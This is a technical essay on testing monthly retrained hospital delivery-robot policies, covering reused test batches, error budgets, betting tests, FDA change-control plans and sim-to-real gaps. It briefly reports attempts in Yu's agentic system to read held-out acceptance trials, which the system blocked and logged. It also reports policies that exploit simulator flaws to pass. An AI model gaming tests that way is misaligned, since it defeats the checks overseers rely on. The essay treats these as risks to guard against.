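The supplier retrains the delivery robot every month, so it runs the gate at least twelve times a year. The 0.30% bound that follows from a clean batch holds for one test of one candidate. Reusing the batch for every candidate saves the slow work of writing 1,000 good scenarios each time, but it weakens the bound because bad candidates get repeated chances to pass, developers learn what is in the batch, and the hospital changes while the batch stays the same.

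### Repeated chances

A candidate with a true violation rate of 0.3% passes 1,000 independent trials about 5% of the time. Suppose the supplier has a bad year and all twelve of its candidates have that rate. If it draws fresh scenarios for each test, the chance of at least one false adoption is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0496)^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If only three of the twelve were that bad, the chance would be 14%. Resubmissions count too, because a supplier that could produce only candidates at 0.3% and retrained after each rejection would have one accepted after about 20 attempts on average. The hospital therefore needs a record of every attempt, not just the passes.

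Suppose all twelve of a year's candidates are tested on the same batch, and all mishandle the same 0.3% of encounters every time. The batch either contains such an encounter or it doesn't, so all twelve get the same verdict. The chance of at least one false adoption is then 5%, compared with 46% when each candidate gets a fresh batch, but if the batch misses the fault, all twelve bad candidates pass. If each candidate had a different fault, the chance would be about 46% even with a shared batch. Successive versions of one policy probably fall somewhere in between. The expected number of false adoptions is the same in all these cases, 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 a year, but a fixed batch concentrates them in the years when the supplier happened to draw an unlucky batch.

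Testing many versions also inflates the best score. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, had a language model manage the retraining and testing of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on ten simulated tasks. In an early round, one version succeeded in 63 of 100 trials and became the baseline for later rounds, none of which beat it. When Yu tested that version again, over 1,200 trials in all, it succeeded in 56.5%. With that much noise, the best of 27 such scores overstates the true success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average.

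### Learning the test

Suppose a candidate commits four violations in the batch, all involving patients who step out of side rooms. The developers watch the recordings, add demonstrations of those four scenarios to the training data and retrain. The robot may learn to slow down near every side room, which lowers its true violation rate, or only at those four doors in that lighting, which leaves the rate close to 0.4%. Either way, the new candidate could pass all 1,000 trials. The bound doesn't apply in either case, because the formula assumes that nobody shaped the policy around the test scenarios.

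Developers can overfit to a test even if they never see its scenarios. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer of a prediction model who learned only whether each change passed. The model was already the best possible, and each of the developer's 50 proposed changes made it worse by giving weight to an irrelevant variable. The developer tested every change on the same 100 cases, and each test allowed a 10% chance of wrongly passing a change. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. In 75% of the runs, at least one harmful change passed. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's accuracy score (on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

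The 75% comes from repeated chances, since the simulated developer had nothing to learn from until the first change passed. After that, learning led to more wrong approvals, because the developer used each one to decide where to look for the next.

The supplier can check for this by taking a candidate that passed the old batch and running it on an equally large set of fresh scenarios from the same source. If the candidate isn't overfitted to the old batch, each violation is equally likely to turn up in either set. Given five violations in total, all five would then fall in the fresh set only about 3% of the time, so that result would be fairly good evidence of overfitting.

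### The hospital changes

A batch can also become less useful as the robot's encounters change, even if the developers do nothing. Suppose the hospital opens a rehabilitation ward, and encounters with wheelchairs, which the batch doesn't include, grow to 5% of the total. If the policy commits a violation in 4% of them, they add 0.2 percentage points to its violation rate, and the gate can't detect the increase.

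Reusing a batch can also cause the gate to reject correct candidates after a rule changes. If the hospital revises its priority list, a candidate that follows the new list violates the old criteria and is rejected. Each scenario should therefore carry a date and the version of the rules that its verdict depends on, so that the supplier can find the outdated ones when a rule changes. The supplier also has to test the incumbent again on the revised batch, because the incumbent's old score came from a different test.

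### Keeping the acceptance scenarios apart

The basic way to prevent learning of the test scenarios is to split them into a development set and an acceptance set. Developers can study the development set, train on it and rerun it as often as they like. The acceptance set is used only for the adoption decision and is kept by someone outside the development team, preferably the hospital or an independent tester. All variants of a scenario template should go in the same set. If a patient steps out of a side room in both sets and only the lighting differs, the developers have in effect seen the acceptance test.

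Yu's system enforced this kind of split in software. It blocked and logged three simulated attempts to read the held-out trials before the final acceptance stage. The policy then failed the acceptance test, with a success rate of 53.9% against a target of 70%.

A supplier usually needs to know which hidden scenarios its candidate failed in order to fix the fault, but those scenarios are then no longer hidden. After releasing any failed scenarios to the developers, the hospital has to redraw the whole acceptance sample, because replacing only the failed ones could let a faulty candidate pass. Suppose a candidate fails 4 scenarios out of 1,000 and the supplier resubmits it unchanged. It has already passed the other 996, so only the four replacements can reveal the fault, and at a violation rate of 0.4% it passes all four about 98% of the time.

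Drawing a new batch of scenarios in a simulator takes little work. The supplier freezes the candidate and hands over the file, and the hospital then picks a random number from which the simulator generates the month's scenarios. The supplier can't have trained on scenarios that didn't exist yet. It can still learn the generator's patterns, though, because 1,000 new variants of the same 50 templates are likely to resemble earlier ones. The hospital therefore has to add templates over time, which remains slow and expensive.

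Fresh scenarios make versions harder to compare. If the March candidate has three violations and the April candidate has six on a different batch, April's batch may have been harder. With a fixed batch, the supplier can compare both candidates on each scenario. Even this comparison is inexact. When Yu reran the same policy with the same random seed, 22 of 100 trials ended differently, although the total number of successes was the same.

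The supplier can get most of the benefit of a fixed batch without its drawbacks by running both the candidate and the incumbent on each month's fresh scenarios. This restores the paired comparison and requires only one more run. To compare policies a year apart, the supplier can keep the old files and rerun those as well.

### How much feedback is safe?

Sometimes the acceptance scenarios are too much work to replace, for instance if nurses and lawyers had to agree on the verdict for each one. The hospital can then reuse them and limit what it reports to the developer. Feng and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the developer learns only "pass" or "fail".

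With so little feedback, we can count the ways a developer could respond. There is one first candidate. The second can depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second candidates, then four possible third ones, and so on. Over $T$ tests this makes a tree of $2^T - 1$ possible candidates, or 4,095 for a year of monthly tests. If each candidate has at most a 5%/4,095 chance of being falsely adopted, the chance of any false adoption during the year is at most 5%, whatever strategy the developer follows.

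For a limit of 0.3%, the zero-violation rule then requires 3,766 clean trials instead of 998, but the same batch can be used all year. If the hospital also reveals which of the three groups of scenarios (people, allocation, rules) contained a violation, each test has eight possible reports, and the batch needs about 8,700 trials. If developers see the verdict on every scenario, no batch is large enough, because enlarging the batch increases the number of possible reports faster than it adds evidence.

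Dividing the allowed error equally over the whole tree is wasteful, since the developer follows only one path through it. Feng and colleagues improve on this by recycling the error, so that when a candidate passes, its share goes to later tests. This works because the guarantee concerns the chance of at least one false adoption. If the candidate that passed was good, adopting it was not an error, so its share is still available. If it was bad, a false adoption has already happened, and later ones don't change whether there was at least one. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how many bad policies are adopted after the first, which might matter to a hospital.

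They also account for how similar successive versions are. In one variant, the developer specifies an exact retraining recipe in advance, and the correction is milder the more closely the real candidates resemble those the recipe would have produced. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, where most changes were improvements, equal division approved 2 changes on average, recycling approved 4.5, and the variant with the recipe approved 5.5. The ranking was the same but the differences were smaller on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead.

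These were prediction models, not robots, but the procedures need only a p-value from each test, and the hospital's gate can provide one. After $N$ trials with no violations, the p-value for the hypothesis that the violation rate is at least 0.3% is $0.997^N$.

### An error budget

If every test uses fresh scenarios, the feedback developers got from earlier tests no longer matters, and the only correction needed is for the repeated chances of error. Allowing a 5% chance of error in every test is too lenient, because those chances could add up to 100% after 20 tests. Dividing a total of 5% equally among twelve monthly tests works for a year but leaves no allowance for later tests.

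An error budget can instead last indefinitely if the shares shrink fast enough. One such schedule, which Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use for an unlimited sequence of policy updates, gives test $k$ = 0, 1, 2, … the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)} = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{k+1} - \frac{1}{k+2}\right)$$

In the second form, each negative term cancels the positive term of the next test, so the total stays below $\alpha$ however many tests there are. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the hospital's tests would look like this:

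| Test | Level | Clean trials needed for a 0.3% limit | Upper bound from 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ($k$ = 0) | 2.5% | 1,228 | 0.37% |
| Second | 0.83% | 1,594 | 0.48% |
| Third | 0.42% | 1,825 | 0.55% |
| Fourth | 0.25% | 1,995 | 0.60% |
| Twelfth | 0.032% | 2,678 | 0.80% |

The number of trials needed grows slowly. After ten years of monthly updates, the 120th test would need 4,187 clean trials, about four times as many as a single test that didn't account for reusing the batch. A hospital that kept the batch at 1,000 trials would have to accept a looser bound with each test.

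Every submission, including those that fail, uses up a share of the budget, and the supplier has to fix the schedule before it sees any results. The budget also doesn't correct for what the supplier learns from earlier tests. If the supplier runs all these tests on one fixed batch and studies the failures, the levels in the table are no longer valid.

### Testing as a bet

The budget allows for many candidates, but a supplier may also want to check the results several times while testing one of them. In an ordinary test, each extra check gives the candidate another chance to pass, as with the batch extended from 998 to 1,580 trials. An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often someone checks the data.

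One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis that the candidate is bad. The supplier starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each trial that it will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were exactly the limit $m$. In the form Tangri and Calliess give, the capital after trial $n$ is

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\left(1 + \lambda\,(m - Y_n)\right)$$

where $Y_n$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. The supplier may change $\lambda$ as it goes along, but only before it sees the next result. If the true rate is $m$ or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and nobody can expect to get rich from them. Ville's inequality makes this exact: the chance that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At 5%, the candidate passes as soon as the capital reaches 20.

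Take $m$ = 0.3% and $\lambda$ = 0.5. Each clean trial multiplies the capital by 1.0015, and each violation multiplies it by 0.5015:

- After 1,000 clean trials, the capital is about 4.5.
- If trial 1,001 contains a violation, it drops to about 2.2.
- If all later trials are clean, it reaches 20 at trial 2,461.

With no violations, the candidate would have passed after 1,999 trials. A supplier could instead stake all its capital on each trial. Its capital would then reach 20 after 998 trials without a violation, but a single violation would reduce it to zero. This is the zero-violation rule, and it is the riskiest of these bets.

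Smaller bets require more trials but make the test more tolerant of violations. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a candidate with a true violation rate of 0.05% always passes eventually, after about 2,600 trials on average. The zero-violation gate rejects the same candidate 39% of the time. A candidate with a rate of 0.3% has at most a 5% chance of passing, even if the supplier never stops testing. The test needs a steady supply of fresh scenarios, so a supplier with a fixed batch of 1,000 can't use it this way. To combine the test with the error budget, the hospital raises the target capital to 40 for the first candidate, 120 for the second and 3,120 for the twelfth.

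Yu ran a computer simulation that compared policies after every 100 trials, up to 1,200. When the new policy was only as good as the old one, repeating McNemar's test at each comparison produced a false finding of improvement 16.1% of the time, about three times the test's nominal 5%. A betting test did so 0.3% of the time. When the new policy was 8 points better, the betting test detected the improvement in 61% of cases, after 920 trials on average. The guarantee depended on running both policies from identical starting states. When random disturbances affected each policy separately, the error rates of the trial-by-trial tests rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%.

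### A loop that adopts its own updates

Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, puts many of these ideas into a single program. A language model chooses what to try, other programs do the training, and a fixed rule decides whether a new version replaces the incumbent. The rule compares the gain in success rate with a margin $w$, which is either the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for the difference or a minimum gain that the operator has measured:

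- If the gain is at least $1.5w$, the new version is adopted.
- If the gain is positive but smaller, the two versions go through a paired test.
- If there is no gain, the incumbent stays, and the system has to try a different kind of change.

Yu added the factor of 1.5 after the earlier rule adopted the version that scored 63%, without confirmation, because it had gained exactly 8 points. With the factor and $w$ = 8 points, a new version needs a gain of 12 points. In resampled runs of recorded trials, the stricter rule made 0.001 false promotions per run, compared with 0.005 to 0.021 under the earlier rule. A false promotion is the adoption of a version that isn't truly better at its tasks, and none of these figures measure violations.

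The program also stores each test score with the exact version of the policy that was tested. Once retraining changes the policy, the program marks the score as stale and stops relying on that policy until someone tests it again. The hospital could use the same rule so that last month's pass doesn't count for this month's policy. The rule worked in software tests, but no logged run had yet triggered it.

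The gate was less good at finding the best policy. Yu took eight checkpoints from one training run, tested each in 200 trials, and split the ten tasks into five for choosing a checkpoint and five for judging the choice. Taking the final checkpoint gave 60.0% success on the second five. All seven methods that chose by measured score did 5.6 to 10.0 points worse, and the strict 12-point rule did worst. Different checkpoints were best on the two sets of tasks, so a high score on one set did not reliably predict a high score on the other. The strict rule had a low error rate because a gate that seldom adopts anything makes few false promotions, but such a gate also misses real improvements.

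This was one training run in simulation. The policy improved steadily, which is the most favorable case for taking the last checkpoint, and Yu expects the result to reverse for a policy that gets worse late in training. The result is still a reason not to use the acceptance batch to pick the best of many candidates. The supplier can instead choose one candidate by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the last checkpoint, and test it once.

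### Agreeing the tests before retraining

American medical-device law already allows updates to be approved in advance. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device, but under the U.S. Code it doesn't need to if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact.

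Under FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, a manufacturer retraining a model sets the acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. If a change fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't install the change. The plan should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the tests reflect current patients and care. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the current edition still covers sequestered test sets, triggers for retraining and controls on overfitting.

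The 2024 edition also calls for comparing each new version with both the last version and the original device. The comparison with the original prevents the slow decline that could build up if each version were compared only with the last. In one of its invented examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms. The monitor's ability to detect real emergencies has to stay within a fixed margin of the original's, however many times it has been updated.

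Manufacturers may test several updates on the same data, but under the 2024 edition they should explain how they will avoid learning too much about it. The edition doesn't prescribe a method. Feng and colleagues, four of whom worked at the FDA, cite the agency's interest in such updates as a main reason for their research, and their procedures are one possible method.

A robot that carries meals and equipment is probably not legally a medical device, so its supplier would be adopting the scheme voluntarily. The supplier should be careful with the provision in the 2024 edition that lets a manufacturer repeat a failed test if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. For the delivery robot, this could be a simulator crash that the verdict program scored as a collision. Such errors do happen, but a supplier that investigates only its failures will find reasons to discard only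 failures, and each repeat gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. The hospital could require the same investigation for a random sample of passes and count every repeat against the error budget.

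## How well do simulated results predict what the real robot does?

Every bound calculated so far, including the 0.30% from 1,000 clean trials, applies to the violation rate in simulation. The rate in the corridors could be higher or lower, because the same policy may behave differently on the real robot, a difference called the sim-to-real gap.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes the difference between simulated and real surroundings from the effect of that difference on a given policy's performance. A crude simulator can correctly predict how a policy will perform if it drives slowly and keeps well clear of everyone, because a small error in friction doesn't change the outcome. If the policy brakes at the last moment, a small error can change the outcome, so even a much better simulator can get it wrong. The gap in performance therefore depends on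 the policy as well as the simulator, and retraining can change it even if the simulator stays the same.

They define the performance gap as an absolute difference, but the hospital also needs to know its direction, because bad candidates can pass if the simulation shows too few violations and good ones can fail if it shows too many.

### The parts of the gap

The most familiar errors come from physics, because simulators usually assume rigid bodies and simplified friction. Suppose the hospital's simulator lets the robot brake at 1 m/s², but worn wheels on a wet floor manage only half that. With the robot moving at 1 m/s and a patient walking towards it at 0.5 m/s, the gap needed to stop in time rises from 1.3 to 2.3 metres. A policy that starts braking at 1.5 metres would stop in time in the simulator but hit the patient in the real corridor. Contact errors can also make the simulator report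 violations that wouldn't happen in reality, for instance if the simulated tray is too slippery and an infusion pump slides off it onto someone's foot. Contact is hard to compute well. Abuelsamen cites a study which concluded that all existing contact solvers sacrifice accuracy, robustness or efficiency.

Errors in simulated sensing change the policy's input. A simulated laser scanner may detect a glass door that the real one misses, so the test doesn't show a collision that could happen in reality. The simulator may also draw a shadow so dark that the policy treats it as an obstacle and swerves towards a nurse, which the real robot might not do.

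Timing errors are easy to overlook. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found that one system's released evaluation code sent each command to the simulated robot one step late. This 20-millisecond delay raised the error in predicting the next step by 55%. If the delivery robot's computer is busy and its reaction time grows from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the stopping gap grows from 1.3 to 1.75 metres. Late commands in a simulator can likewise cause a simulated collision that the real robot would have avoided.

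Hardware also changes with use. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage immediately reduces the torque a motor can deliver. A robot with a low battery might be too slow to clear a lift doorway that it always clears in simulation. If the simulated motors are instead weaker than the real ones, the simulation will show the robot blocking doorways that it would clear in reality.

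A simulation can miss a violation if a simulated person steps aside when a real patient would not. It can also record a false violation if a simulated person walks straight into a robot that has already stopped, because the hospital counts any touch as a violation.

Finally, a simulator could reproduce every encounter perfectly and still give the wrong violation rate if the batch contains the wrong mix of situations. If a policy fails mainly on wet floors, for example, the simulated rate will be too low or too high unless wet floors are about as common in the batch as they are where the robot works.

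### A perfect ranking with a tenfold error

To check a simulator, researchers usually run several policies both in the simulator and on hardware, then compare the success rates. Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only how the policies rank. Both equal 1 when the simulated and real rates match exactly, but they can also equal 1 when the rates differ, as they do for the four invented policies in the table, whose simulated violation rates are all a tenth of the real ones.

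| Policy | Simulated rate | Real rate | Chance of 1,000 clean trials | The same chance in an accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| B | 0.02% | 0.2% | 82% | 14% |
| C | 0.05% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| D | 0.1% | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |

Both correlations are exactly 1. A supplier could use the ranking to choose A over D, but the hospital can't use it to judge whether A is good enough. Policies C and D exceed a limit of 0.3%, but the gate would pass C more than half the time.

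Many studies add a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot w_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If the simulator swaps two policies with real success rates of 80% and 60% and ranks a third correctly, the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.13. The MMRV is zero for the four policies in the table, so it doesn't reflect the tenfold error either.

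*GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator for testing robot policies should preserve their real ranking, success rates and risk profile, but the key measure it proposes is a correlation between success rates.

### The same policies in simulation and on hardware

SIMPLER (Li and colleagues, 2024) is the early reference for these comparisons. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes how Li and colleagues ran policies trained only on real robots' data in simulated scenes tuned to match real tests. They also introduced the MMRV metric, which later studies adopted. SIMPLER relies on green-screen compositing, which combines simulated objects with an image of the real background. This suits a fixed camera, but *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha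 and colleagues, 2025) points out that it isn't enough for a camera mounted on the robot's wrist. The same limitation would likely apply to a delivery robot, because its cameras move constantly.

Zhang and colleagues instead used Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from a phone video as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can draw it from any angle. They modelled soft objects as networks of springs, whose stiffness they fitted to videos of a person handling the real object. A robot arm had to pack a plush toy into a box, thread a rope through a clip, and push a T-shaped block into position. The team tested four kinds of policy, each at several stages of training. They ran each version 16 to 27 times on the real robot, depending on the task, and the same number of times in simulation from matching starting positions.

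The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.944 for the toy, 0.901 for the rope and 0.915 for the block. When the team ran 200 simulated trials per version, with a slightly wider range of starting positions in two of the tasks, the lowest correlation was 0.897. IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator, had correlations of only 0.237 for the rope and 0.649 for the block. Small visual differences had a large effect, and the correlation for the block fell to 0.529 without a step that matched the simulated colours to those of the real cameras.

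These results strongly support using simulation to choose between policies, but they are weaker evidence of how accurately it predicts a policy's real success rate, partly because the real tests were small. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence.

The team also replayed the real robots' recorded commands in the simulator, which shows how often the two disagreed about a single trial:

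| Task | Real failures that succeeded in the simulator | Real successes that failed in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Toy | 37 of 169 (22%) | 25 of 131 (19%) |
| Rope | 28 of 105 (27%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Block | 1 of 112 (1%) | 17 of 80 (21%) |

For the toy, the simulator gave the wrong result in 62 of 300 trials, but the overall success rates were close (44% on the real robot, 48% in the simulator) because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out for rare violations, because false alarms would far outnumber misses, as with an inaccurate judge. If a simulator missed 27% of violations and showed one in 8% of clean trials, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.1% would appear to have a rate of about 8%. The replay is a harsh test because the robot couldn't correct its movements when the simulated object ended up in a different place from the real one. The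 gate doesn't have this problem, because its policy responds to what happens in the simulator.

### Video models as simulators

Google DeepMind's simulator uses a video-generation model instead of physics equations. The team trained the model, Veo 2, further on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras would show after a given sequence of movements. The policy chooses its next movements based on the generated images, and the model then generates the images that follow.

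*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with people scoring the generated videos. The simulator ranked the policies well, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The study also edited the starting images to change the background or add unfamiliar objects, then recreated the edited scenes on a real table. For the policy that had done best in the ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would lower performance the most and extra clutter the least, with a correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of change. The study included more than 1,600 real trials in total.

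A simulation that underestimates how often the robot succeeds can also underestimate how often it causes harm. If the simulated arm fails to reach a block, it also fails to hit the hand beside it, which the real arm might hit.

The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. It generated scenes that each contained a hazard and kept only those where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper into contact with a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still on it. The policy did both again when the team recreated the scenes with real props, which is good evidence that the simulator can find real faults. But the team gives no violation rates, and recreating scenes where unsafe behaviour was predicted can't show how often the simulator misses it.

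Trials in the Veo simulator lasted eight seconds, which is short for a corridor encounter. Objects also sometimes appeared spontaneously while the gripper was handling something else. In a batch of hospital scenarios, such an object could block the robot's path and cause a violation that would not occur in the real hospital.

Several newer video simulators have smaller reported errors, but some were compared with another simulator instead of a real robot. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as LIBERO, a physics-based benchmark, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 points on average. A second video model in the same test had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison models overestimated success, showing robots completing tasks after failed grasps. *DreamTrue*'s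 own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against a simulator. Because some models underestimate success and others overestimate it, a hospital can't apply a standard correction factor.

Even a difference of 2.8 points is more than nine times the gate's limit of 0.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because some of the difference is due to chance and an error in success rates near 50% may not carry over to rare violations. Still, the published accuracy figures are far too coarse to confirm that a policy meets a limit this small.

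Simulated results are even less reliable for single trials. *WorldLine* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge from the generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded. With the best simulator it compared, 74% of these judgments were correct.

*RoboWorld* (2026) judges simulated results against real robot evaluations, which is the right way to test a simulator used to decide whether to adopt a policy. But how well the two agree also depends on which policies researchers include. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A retrained policy could do either.

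### Failures that the simulator causes

A trial's result can also come from the simulator's physics rather than the robot's actions. In one simulated trial, a robot placed a can inside a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced cases of simulated objects flying out of their containers to a fixed threshold in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. The threshold sometimes made the engine calculate that an object overlapped the thin wall of its container by about two centimetres when the two weren't touching. The engine then removed the whole false overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which threw the object out.

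The team's auditing program, SIMUGUARD, records every physics step and flags objects that start moving at a contact faster than gravity or the robot can explain. A policy called LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks that involve containers, and 40 of those failures contained such an artifact. The team replayed the affected trials with a cap on how fast the engine could push the object out:

- Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes.
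- Of 19 successes that also contained an artifact, 10 became failures. In some of the original trials, the can had flown out and landed back in the basket.

The errors therefore hid failures as well as inventing them, so an audit has to include the successful trials too.

With a smaller threshold in the engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on these tasks, compared with 89 before, and its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The repair also changed the ranking of five models. The original engine had put a policy called HyVLA first, while the repaired engine ranked the models in the same order as trials on a real robot.

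In the full benchmark, 80 of 2,060 trials contained an artifact. If medicine boxes flew out of the robot's compartment that often in the hospital's simulator, and each one counted as a violation, a candidate would have almost no chance of completing 1,000 trials without a violation. Other engines may produce fewer artifacts. In 700 trials on two benchmarks that use the MuJoCo engine, SIMUGUARD flagged only seven, all of them slow.

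An automatic audit still needs human reviewers. On the can task, engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags, but on two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags marked real artifacts. One in 200 of the unflagged trials the engineers checked contained an artifact.

Artifacts can also affect which scenarios are included in a batch. This benchmark skips any scenario that its scripted demonstration fails. On the can task, 16 of the 22 skipped scenarios contained an ejection, so the engine's errors had removed them before any policy ran.

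### Why a good accuracy score certifies nothing

Singh audited a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, 50 times per simulated second, so a small error can grow.

Singh tested whether the rate of that growth could identify bad simulators. The method starts two copies of a simulator from almost identical states, gives them the same commands, and measures how fast they diverge. If the gap grows, the simulator amplifies its own errors. The test correctly flagged simulators that their developers had trained to predict only one step ahead, but it missed other bad ones. Of the 97 simulators in the main test, 17 were so inaccurate after two seconds that assuming the robot hadn't moved would have been better, and 15 of those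 17 passed. A bad simulator can pass because its two copies converge on the same wrong prediction. The test also flagged the original developers' own simulator, which had low errors. It is therefore useful for deciding which simulators to investigate, but it can't certify that any of them are accurate.

A simulator's short-term accuracy was also a poor guide to whether it would produce working policies. Singh made 18 slightly retrained copies of the original simulator, and all of them predicted a separate physics model of the robot more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that mostly failed to walk.

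Testing a policy in the same simulator it was trained in is especially risky, because training tends to favour policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Singh built three simulators from recordings that contained 10,000 time steps of walking and no falls, so the simulators had no data on what a fall looks like. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of trials there, but in all 80 trials in the original physics simulator. They also scored higher in Singh's simulators than a policy that could walk scored in the original. A supplier could reduce this risk by using a different simulator for the adoption gate from the one used for training.

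The original simulator's uncertainty estimates were good at indicating which predictions were worse than others, but they were much too small. After two seconds, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected from accurate estimates.

The most promising check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator and see whether it still walked. This ranked the simulators much better than their prediction error eight steps ahead did, though Singh treated the check as a secondary analysis. The hospital's supplier could similarly run the incumbent policy in each new version of the simulator and check whether the policy's known faults and near misses appear.

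Singh worked alone, on one robot with one gait on flat ground. Both the recordings and the reference came from simulations, so the audit contains no measurement of a real robot. It still shows clearly that policies that almost never fail in one simulator can fail every time in another.

### Simulated people

The simulated people are probably the least realistic part of the hospital's simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues say that human behaviour is complex, context-dependent and often irrational, but that simulators typically reduce people to simple agents with preset movements and a few basic reactions to the robot. They warn that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave.

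The simplest simulated person follows a fixed path and ignores the robot. A common alternative, the social-force model, moves people as if one force pulled them towards their destination and others pushed them away from walls and from each other. This produces plausible crowds, but everyone in them notices the robot and steps aside. A simulator can also replay the paths of people recorded in the hospital. The paths are realistic, but those people were reacting to the incumbent policy. If the candidate policy drives the robot faster or on a different side of the corridor, a recorded patient can't respond and may walk straight through it.

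Researchers often check a model of pedestrians by starting a simulated person where a recorded one stood and measuring the average distance between their paths. This average can hide the behaviour that matters most. If one patient in 50 freezes in front of the robot instead of stepping aside, a model in which everyone steps aside would still match the other 49 recordings well. A candidate that relies on people moving would then commit a violation in about 2% of these real encounters and in none of the simulated ones. The hospital should therefore also compare the extremes, such as the shortest reaction distances and how often people freeze, turn back or stumble.

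There is much less to compare for children and patients. Aljalbout and colleagues don't distinguish them from other people when describing how simulators model human behaviour. If a month of the hospital's logs contains ten encounters with children, and the simulated child behaves realistically in all ten, the simulation could still be wrong up to 26% of the time under the zero-violation rule. Falls are even harder to model. A simulator built from logs in which no patient falls may have the same defect as Singh's simulators.

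The hospital can't drive a robot at frail patients to find out how they react. Staff could play a patient with a walking frame to test the robot's sensors and brakes, but they won't react the way a confused or frightened person would. Tests with props can show that a gripper moves towards a hand, but not whether a person would pull their hand away in time.

The supplier could instead simulate a wide range of patient reactions, such as stepping aside, freezing or stepping back into the robot's path, and require the robot to avoid violations in every case. The supplier could then find faults without knowing how common each reaction is. But no robot can avoid a person who is determined to collide with it, so the criteria would have to exclude contact that the robot couldn't have prevented. The results also wouldn't give a violation rate for the real hospital, because that rate depends on how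 often each reaction occurs.

### Screening candidates or estimating risk

None of these studies compares the rate of safety or ethical violations in simulation with the rate on a real robot. The tests on hardware measured task success. The Gemini Robotics Team's search for unsafe behaviour comes closest, but it confirmed individual examples rather than comparing rates. The hospital therefore can't use any of these results to convert a simulated bound of 0.30% into a bound for the real robot.

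The gap probably varies across the hospital's scenarios. When two wards request the last infusion pump, the robot's decision may depend only on digital messages and the priority list. If the simulator sends the policy exactly the same messages, it has little physics to get wrong, and the remaining errors would come from the data, such as an outdated urgency score. The same applies to the painkiller scenario if an electronic reader checks the visitor's badge. If the policy has to recognise the badge through a camera, sensing errors matter again. Simulated results are least reliable in the 400 scenarios with people, which are also the ones where someone could get hurt.

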